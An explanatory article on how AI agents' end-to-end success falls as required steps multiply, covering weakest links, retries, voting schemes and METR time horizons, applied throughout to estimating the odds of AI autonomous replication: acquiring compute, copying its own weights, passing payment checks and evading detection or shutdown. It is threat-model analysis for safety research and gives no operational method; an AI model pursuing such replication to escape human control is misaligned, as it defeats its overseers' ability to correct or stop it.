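# Why AI Success Falls as Required Steps Multiply, and What One Hard Step Means for Autonomous Replication

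## How the chances of separate steps combine

A conjunctive task succeeds only if every required step succeeds. For example, a card payment goes through only if the account holds enough money, the card is valid and the network is up. The chance of completing a conjunctive task can never exceed the chance of passing its hardest step, and with many steps it is usually well below that. Engineers have used this arithmetic since the 1940s to predict whether machines with many parts will work. AI safety researchers need it because some of the dangers they study would require an AI system to get a series of steps right.

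Autonomous replication is the clearest case. It means an AI system obtaining computers, running copies of itself on them and keeping those copies running without human control. The system would need money or some other way to get computing power, and a computer able to run it, which for a large model means one with expensive specialised chips. It would also need its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It would have to install the right software, start a working copy, and avoid detection, or at least avoid being shut down, for as long as the copy was to run.

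None of these parts is much use without the others. A rented machine does nothing for the system until the weights are copied onto it and run. If the machine's owner switches off the working copy after an hour, the system has not meaningfully replicated. Strength in one part also does not make up for weakness in another, since great skill at installing software doesn't help a system that never gets a machine.

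Researchers often know more about how an AI performs on the parts of a task than on the whole, because component benchmarks, which test the required skills one at a time, are cheaper and safer to run than the full task. But they want to know the chance of end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task in one run without help. Estimating that chance from the component scores takes only elementary probability, but it is easy to get wrong.

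### Steps of equal difficulty

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI agent passes each with probability p, and the steps are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the chance of passing another. Over many runs, a share p passes the first step. A share p of those passes the second, which leaves p × p of the original runs. After n steps, the share that has passed every step is p^n.

The chance of completing a task falls quickly as the number of required steps grows. Ten steps at 90% each give 0.9^10, or 35%. A hundred steps at 99% each give 37%, so an agent that fails one step in a hundred on average will fail most hundred-step tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−εn) on the chance of success over n steps, where ε is the chance of failure at each step. The product εn is the average number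 of failures in n steps, and once it reaches one, the chance of success is at most about 37%.

Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to half, n = ln 0.5 / ln p. This is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and between six and seven at p = 0.9. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any success rate s as n = ln s / ln p. An agent with p = 0.99 completes 69-step tasks half the time, but if the user wants it to succeed nine times in ten, the tasks can be only ten steps long.

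Sinha and colleagues are interested in a hopeful implication of the same formula. When step accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a trivial gain on a short test, but it moves the point at which success falls to half from 69 steps to 138. Concluding from p^n that long tasks will stay out of reach therefore requires assuming that p will stop rising.

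The formula also applies to staying undetected if each day counts as a step. A copy with a 1% chance of being shut down each day has even odds of lasting 69 days. This assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing is the same in each further unit of time or work.

As a simplification, Sinha and colleagues assume that p stays constant, that steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The first assumption failed in their own experiments, where step accuracy fell as runs went on. This lowers the chance of success, though repairs, where they happen, raise it. So p^n is best treated as a baseline, useful partly because departures from it show that other factors are affecting success.

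### Unequal steps and the weakest link

Real tasks mix easy steps with hard ones, and passing one step often changes the odds of passing the next. Of the runs that reach a step, the share that pass it is the step's conditional success rate. The end-to-end success rate is exactly the product of these conditional rates.

To see why, suppose 1,000 runs start, 800 pass the first step, 400 of those pass the second, and 100 of those pass the third and last. The conditional success rates are 80%, 50% and 25%. Their product is 10%, which matches the 100 runs in 1,000 that finished, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. The steps don't need to be independent, because the conditional rates already include any influence earlier steps have on later ones. For example, if agents that pass the first step tend to be good at the second, the second rate is higher, and so is the product.

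The calculation is exact only if each step's success rate comes from runs that actually reached that step. An agent that starts at step three from a prepared position faces a different test from one that must work with the results of steps one and two, which can include unnoticed mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using the AI model Claude to annotate them. The error behind the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the agents kept working for a median of another 67% of the run before the failure became visible. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show why a step can be harder in the middle of a task than when tested on its own.

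The weakest link is the required step with the lowest conditional success rate. The end-to-end success rate cannot exceed that step's rate, because the end-to-end rate is the product of all the steps' conditional rates, and none of them is above one.

If a task has eight steps, seven with a 95% chance of success and one with a 5% chance, the chance of end-to-end success is 0.95^7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. Making the seven good steps perfect raises it only to 5%, while improving the weak step alone to 95% raises it to 66%. A gain of one percentage point at the weak step raises end-to-end success 19 times as much as the same gain at any other step. The average success rate across the eight steps is 84%, which would look respectable in a summary of a component benchmark but is almost unrelated to the 3.5% chance of completing the task.

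The chance of passing the least likely step caps the chance of overall success, which can be much lower. With eight independent steps at 95% each, the cap is 95%, but the chance of completing all eight is 66%. The cap is therefore informative mainly when it is low, because it then shows that overall success is unlikely. It also applies only to steps the goal requires. If another route to the goal avoids a step, that step doesn't belong in the product.

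The first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed despite high-quality parts, either exploding on the launching pad or landing in the English Channel, according to Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*. Robert Lusser then derived the product law that now carries his name. It states that if a system works only when all its components work, its reliability equals the product of theirs, under special assumptions, chiefly that the components fail independently. According to a textbook footnote reposted by Technocrazed, the designers had first assumed that the missile was as reliable as its weakest part, then as reliable as its average part, before the mathematician Erich Pieruschka helped them arrive at the product. Lusser later drew too strong a conclusion from the law. According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, he told a reporter in the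 1950s that people could never go to the moon because too much could go wrong, but astronauts landed there in 1969. Economists know the idea from Kremer (1993), who named *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. Each worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. A better worker therefore adds most where the colleagues are already good, and small differences in skill lead to large differences in output.

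### When only separate scores are known

Measuring conditional success rates requires runs of the whole task, which often nobody has done. Researchers then have only a separate score for each skill. Even if an agent that scores 90% on a skill would also pass the matching step in 90% of full runs, these scores don't determine the end-to-end success rate, because they don't show whether failures at different steps occur in the same runs or in different ones.

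The scores do set limits on the overall success rate. It is at most the lowest score, for the reason already given, and at least the sum of the n scores minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The lower limit comes from adding up failures. If each of eight steps succeeds in 95% of runs, each fails in 5%. In the worst case, no two steps fail in the same run, so 40% of runs fail and 60% succeed.

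| Separate scores | Lowest possible success | If steps are independent | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps at 95% | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| Ten steps at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| A hundred steps at 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| Seven steps at 95%, one at 5% | 0% | 3.5% | 5% |

An agent that scores 90% on each of ten required steps could complete the whole task anywhere from never to nine times in ten. If it scores 5% on even one step, the range is much narrower, because it can complete the task at most 5% of the time.

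Where the overall success rate falls in this range depends on how the outcomes of the steps are correlated. If the same unlucky or badly configured runs tend to fail at every step, the other runs tend to pass every step, and the overall rate rises towards the lowest single-step score. This is plausible for AI agents, since the same model works through every step with the same harness (the software around a model that lets it run commands and act as an agent), and a fault in either will show up repeatedly. If passing one step makes another harder, the overall rate falls towards the lower limit. A fixed budget has this effect, because time or money spent on one step is no longer available for the next. Multiplying the scores gives the overall rate if the steps are independent, but without evidence about how the failures overlap, there is no particular reason to trust that figure over others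 in the range.

The assumption that component scores carry over to the full task is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues gave language models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and measured success on the second. Across four DeepSeek models, the success rate was 36.2% when the prompt included nothing about the first problem and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the answer itself may not have caused the difference. But the second problem was the same in both conditions, and its success rate still changed by 21 points with the rest of the prompt. The limits in the table therefore apply only as far as the conditions of the component benchmarks resemble those of the full task.

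### Retries and terminal failures

So far, the agent has had only one try at each step. Kremer's model has a similar restriction, in that quantity cannot substitute for quality. For example, a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. An AI agent can sometimes substitute quantity for quality by trying a step again.

If each try succeeds with probability p, tries are independent and failures have no consequences, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. A step with a 5% success rate per try has a 40% chance of success within ten tries, 90% within 45 and 99% within 90. With unlimited tries of this kind, the step is certain to succeed eventually, so it no longer lowers the chance of completing the whole task.

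That conclusion depends on p being the same every time, and an average doesn't show whether it is. If a model has a 10% chance on half of all problems and no chance on the rest, its average is 5%, but unlimited retries can't raise its success rate above 50%. Differences in difficulty like these may explain another result from Liu and colleagues, who asked eight models to solve both problems of a pair in one run. Average success was 8.2% with a single run and 33.3% with the largest number of runs they recorded, which was 32 for one model and 128 for the others. If every model had had an 8.2% chance on every pair, 32 runs would have raised success to 94%. Single and repeated runs used different sampling settings, so the gap between 33.3% and 94% is not a clean measurement, but it is large enough to justify caution when extrapolating from a single-try success rate to success over many tries.

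The chance of success also depends on whether the agent retries each step or the whole task. Liu and colleagues give an example with two problems, each solved half the time, and two tries. If the agent must solve both problems in the same run, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25)^2, or 43.75%. If it can try each problem twice separately, it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%. The first method discards a correct answer whenever the other answer is wrong. In the eight-step task above, ten attempts at the whole chain give a 30% chance of success, while ten attempts at each step in turn give 40% with much less work.

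Being able to retry steps matters more as tasks get longer. Liu and colleagues imagine a task of 100 steps in which a check rejects half of all attempts at each step, and only 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. An agent that may try each step up to 12 times has a more than 95% chance of completing the task, and uses fewer than 200 attempts on average. An agent with one try per step would succeed less than once in 10^30 runs.

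The result in that example depends on the agent's check, because retrying does nothing about a wrong result that the agent has accepted. To guarantee a 95% chance of success over 100 steps, the formula of Liu and colleagues allows about one wrong result in 1,950 accepted ones, assuming the worst case, in which no later step repairs the damage. Present agents may be far from that standard. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but the response never removed the error. A sample of failed runs underrepresents successful repairs, so these figures overstate how often agents fail to correct their errors in general.

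In other failures, the agent knows about the problem but cannot go back. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its actions in the outside world, and that the restored agent may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. The extreme case is a terminal failure, such as being detected and shut down, which ends the whole attempt and makes a retry impossible.

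Terminal failures change the arithmetic of retries completely. Let p be the chance of success on each try, and d the chance that a failure is terminal. A try can then end in one of three ways: success, with probability p; terminal failure, with probability (1 − p)d; or a harmless failure, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), after which the agent is back where it began. Write Q for the chance of eventual success with no limit on the number of tries. Then Q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)Q, and solving for Q gives

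Q = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Harmless failures drop out of the formula, so the chance of eventual success depends only on the rate of success relative to the rate of terminal failure. The table applies the formula to the step with a 5% success rate, and then to the eight-step task, in which the agent gets a single try at each of the other seven steps.

| Chance that a failure is terminal (d) | Eventual success at the 5% step | Success at the whole eight-step task | Average number of tries at the step |
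|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 20 |
| 1% | 84% | 59% | 17 |
| 5% | 51% | 36% | 10 |
| 20% | 21% | 15% | 4 |
| 100% | 5% | 3.5% | 1 |

At d = 0 the agent can get past the step just by retrying. At d = 1 it has only one try, so its chance of completing the whole task can be no higher than p. The chance of getting through the step falls fastest when d is small, and a 5% risk per failure already halves it. For a step this hard, d is therefore as useful as p for predicting whether the step will stop an agent, but a benchmark that resets the environment after each failure measures only p.

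The formula treats p and d as fixed, but they may change in real attempts. An agent that learns from its failures raises p, and a bank or cloud provider that grows suspicious after several odd requests raises d. Even so, the formula distinguishes between obstacles that have the same chance of success per attempt. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting a payment accepted and a 5% chance of keeping a copy running unnoticed. If a declined payment costs it only time, it can keep trying until one goes through. If someone notices the only running copy and deletes it, the agent cannot try again.

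## Long chains of simple steps: a running-sum test and a million-move puzzle

Long tasks tend to have more steps and harder ones, so when an AI agent fails at a long task, it is hard to tell whether length or difficulty caused the failure. Two experiments from 2025 isolated length by making every step easy. In one, language models lost track of a running total within about fifteen additions. In the other, a system built on a small model made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without a mistake. That system corrected errors before they could affect later moves, which is possible only for some kinds of step.

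### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that matched 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the new total. Since the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only had to look up numbers and add them.

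The main test covered seven models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters from two freely downloadable families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

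Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell fastest when they had to look up the numbers, add them and keep the total all at once. Testing lookup and addition separately would not have revealed the difficulty, which was keeping the total while doing the rest.

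Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although most models were nearly perfect at the start. This fits the formula in the previous section, under which small gains in step accuracy matter most when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 90% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step to the length at which success falls to half, while raising it from 99% to 99.1% adds about eight steps.

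### Why accuracy falls during a run

Step accuracy fell as runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop was not simply the result of earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

The researchers considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first is length, since a model's input grows with every turn and models often do worse with long inputs. The second is that the input accumulates the model's own mistakes. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total may be the likelier continuation. Length and mistakes increase together in an ordinary run. To separate their effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and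 measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which points to the length of the input. Accuracy at the same turn fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, which length cannot explain. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length, but not by errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean record, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes.

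Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that this training rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or that the models treated each turn as new because the record no longer contained their earlier reasoning. For models that did not reason, showing only the most recent turns helped. Telling models to check their earlier totals was less reliable, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

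Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could handle only a handful of words without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could handle more than 100. Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the figures don't show the limits of current models. A model can, in principle, add a list in parallel, which makes this a weaker test of long chains than the turn-by-turn version.

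In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, number the records in a 400-step task. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed the number in one of the model's earlier answers by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct number, the model returned to the correct numbering within two steps in all 20 runs. A simple record kept outside the model can therefore prevent some failures in long tasks, if something reliable maintains it.

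A model can also carry exact information much further than the running-sum results might suggest. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character code. This took 196 dependent calls to software tools, and the model had to carry four large numbers exactly from each call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) got it right. With 99% accuracy per call, only 14% would be expected to. Another 71 runs never produced a code, so the true success rate is probably well below 62%. It remains uncertain because some of those 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

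Success in that experiment collapsed when the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, which seems to conflict with the idea that removing old reasoning protects a model. But the MD5 calculation requires more bookkeeping than the running sum, where the last answer contains everything the model needs to carry forward.

Length still matters for much newer models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D worlds, and average scores fell as the number of stages grew. On one set of tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model's scores stayed comparatively stable when it ran in the Codex CLI harness, so the decline depends on the harness as well as the model. Unlike the running-sum test, this benchmark does not keep the difficulty of each step constant.

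### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, assumed that models would make occasional mistakes and looked for a way to correct them. They tested their approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to produce the whole solution themselves had succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, and six disks take at least 63 moves.

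The system, called MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call supplies the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The strategy fully determines each move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not move the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to know how long a chain of steps language models could execute.

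Splitting the task keeps the input short and free of old mistakes, but a new mistake can still pass into every later position. MAKER therefore requests each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, for example, an answer wins at three votes to none or four to one.

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, votes are independent, and each vote is right with probability p. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The odds of accepting the right answer are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k to one, and the chance of accepting the wrong one is

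1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

At 99% accuracy per vote this is 1 / (1 + 99^k). The table shows what that means for the whole puzzle.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of error per move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | effectively zero (about 10^−4577) |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | effectively zero (about 10^−46) |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

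A lead of four votes turns almost certain failure into almost certain success, and reaching it takes only slightly more than four votes per move on average. Each additional vote of lead allows a chain about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. Voting relies on the right answer being the most common one, so unlike the retries in the previous section, it needs no separate check that an answer is right.

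Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves. They then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of finishing, and the expected cost. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Model | Error per vote | Required lead (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
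| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

The most accurate model in the table was not the cheapest to use, because a less accurate model can need more votes and still cost less overall if its price per vote is low enough. The researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because they found access to it more dependable. With k = 3, gpt-4.1-mini completed the puzzle without an error. At its estimated error rate, one vote per move would have led to about 2,300 wrong moves. The formula gives a 99% chance of success for this setting, although one successful run cannot show that the true figure is that high.

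Before counting votes, the system also discarded answers as suspect if they were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed average accuracy. It helped more by reducing shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and used software to repair bad formatting, and it fell when they discarded such answers.

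Some shared errors remained. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. In sample answers for the two wrong candidates, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. The researchers had checked for shared errors beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. But at an error rate of 0.22% per vote, each run would contain only about 22 errors, so the test could easily have missed a handful of unusually hard moves among a million.

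### Where voting stops working

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD*, using a different puzzle, that a few such moves are enough to make the method fail. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The researchers supplied the strategy, split the task into single moves and required a lead of three votes, as Meyerson and colleagues had done. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

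The model made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few wrong more than half the time, often because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces. The chain is most likely to fail at these moves, and voting makes them less reliable. If each vote is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé instead had o4-mini predict several moves ahead from neighbouring positions and combined the predictions, which raised success at n = 13 from zero to 76%. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixture of models might do better than repeated votes from one.

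Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy, even when the average voter is very accurate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of an unlimited number of voters whose judgements partly depend on a common factor. If each voter is right 99% of the time and the common factor accounts for half the variation in their judgements, the majority is wrong about once in 2,000 decisions. Even with unlimited voters, that would mean more than 500 errors over the roughly one million moves of the 20-disk puzzle.

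Voting also requires that an agent can repeat a step freely before acting on the result. In MAKER, each vote is only a proposal, and a wrong one costs a fraction of a cent. An agent making a payment can vote on what to enter in a form, but the bank decides whether to accept it, and each submission is a real attempt that may cost money or attract attention. The failures are also not independent, because an agent that fails an identity check for lack of a valid document will still lack it on every later attempt, however many copies of the model agree on what to do.

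The method also depends on knowing what the steps are. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes MAKER as executing a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having the model divide up the problem itself, and with enough votes it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly. But multiplication has fixed rules, whereas an agent trying to stay undetected faces people who can change what they look for.

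Other parts of autonomous replication are more like the puzzle. An agent can repeat a software installation on a clean machine and test whether the program runs. Voting and similar corrections could make such steps very reliable, but they would do little to raise the chance of completing the whole task if a payment or identity check remained the step most likely to fail.

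## How success falls as tasks get longer: METR's time horizons

Researchers can count the steps in the running sum and the Towers of Hanoi, but not in most real work. One programmer may fix a bug in ten actions and another in two hundred, so there is no obvious n to put into p^n. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

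In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A 50% horizon is the length of task at which an agent fails half the time. When a failure does serious damage or can't be undone, the length of task the agent completes 80% or 99% of the time is more useful. Calculating that length from the 50% horizon requires an assumption about how the chance of failure changes as tasks get longer.

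### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They start without background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

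A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 29% had no valid human timing. For those, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

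log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and each doubling of task length lowers it by β. The 50% horizon, T, is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b), where b = β / ln 2 describes how steeply success falls around T.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

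The estimates become less certain as horizons approach the length of the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Errors in the human timings add to the uncertainty. A forum user, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic timing error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better established than the horizon of any one model.

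### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent's success might fall with task length the way a radioactive substance decays. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through the first hour also has a 50% chance of getting through the second if it gets that far, so its chance of completing a two-hour task is 25%.

In general, a constant hazard rate λ gives a success rate of e^(−λt). This equals one half when t = T, so λ = ln 2 / T, and the success rate on a task of length t is

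2^(−t/T).

The 50% horizon is therefore the agent's half-life. The formula has the same form as p^n, with human working time in place of the number of steps. Solving for t shows that the agent succeeds at rate s on tasks of length T × log₂(1/s).

| Success rate | Task length as a share of T | Task length if T is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 4.1 hours |
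| 99% | 1.4% | 23 minutes |

So an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of 23 minutes or less. Raising its success rate from 50% to 99% on tasks of a fixed length requires T to grow 69-fold. That is about six doublings, which would take 22 months at 3.6 months each.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which offer a comparison. The table uses METR's figures for two 2025 OpenAI models, as posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

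| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The half-life model is too optimistic in both cases. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% of the 50% horizon, but METR's 80% horizons are 22% and 18% of the 50% horizons. If the same ratios held for a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be five or six hours instead of the predicted 8.7.

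This is a weaker test than it looks because METR calculates both horizons from its fitted curve, so the table is partly comparing one formula with another. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's formula fits poorly for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the range that contains both of these 80% horizons. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, even though the longest took people fifteen times as long as the shortest.

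That finding also fits poorly with the half-life model. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent with a ten-minute horizon would complete 87% of two-minute tasks and only 12.5% of half-hour ones. The real drop is much smaller because the tasks are nearly equally difficult, so the risk of failure per minute of human work varies with task length.

The choice of formula matters most at high success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of six to ten minutes, using the steepness implied by the figures for o3 and GPT-5. A constant hazard rate gives 23 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

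### Falling hazard rates and mixtures of tasks

Success that drops quickly at first and more slowly later implies a falling hazard rate. The curves for o3 and GPT-5 have this shape. Their values of b are about 0.9 and 0.8, and in METR's formula the hazard rate falls throughout whenever b is 1 or less. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same curve, so the shape doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

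Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ in difficulty for an AI model. In METR's example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each of two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind and 40 hours on the other. Its average success rate would give a 50% horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, close to the figures for GPT-5. With a single constant hazard rate for all tasks and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 45 minutes. The average falls quickly at short task lengths because the agent is failing more of the harder tasks. Once it fails nearly all of those, the average can fall only as fast as success on the easier tasks.

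*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) shows how far such averages can depart from a constant hazard rate. Ten freely downloadable models attempted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The researchers sorted the tasks into four bands by estimated human working time.

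| Human working time | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline in these averages slows and then reverses, with success dropping by 16.5 points, then by 9.3, and then rising by 1.6. This contradicts Khanal and colleagues' statement that reliability falls "super-linearly", meaning at an increasing rate, as tasks get longer and more complex. Tasks in the last band take at least two hours, which is 24 times the five-minute maximum in the first. Even at that minimum ratio, a constant hazard rate that matched the first band would predict success of about 0.15% in the last, and an accelerating decline would predict even less.

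The rise of 1.6 points may mean nothing, since each band contains different tasks. The levelling off is harder to dismiss, and differences between fields probably explain much of it. Scores that give credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest for software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A person needs hours to read and reconcile five long documents, but a model can read them with a few commands. Khanal and colleagues recognise that a task that takes a person longer may not require more actions from an agent, and they define complexity by field as well as length. Their claim is therefore more plausible for software than for the benchmark as a whole.

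They expected the decline to accelerate partly because errors cluster, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. Clustering makes results more variable, but for a given average error rate it makes an agent more likely to complete a long task, as correlation between steps generally does.

### Rising hazard rates within a run

To find out whether an agent is more likely to fail later in a task, researchers need tasks of the same kind at different lengths. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) built four such families of tasks and used them to test nine models, all much older than today's best. In three of the families, the model had to keep account balances, follow the value of a variable or apply a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, an agent had to follow a chain of links, each visible only after the agent had inspected the one before it.

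Mittal compared three ways success could decline for each combination of model and task. Geometric decline, a constant chance of failure at each step, fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

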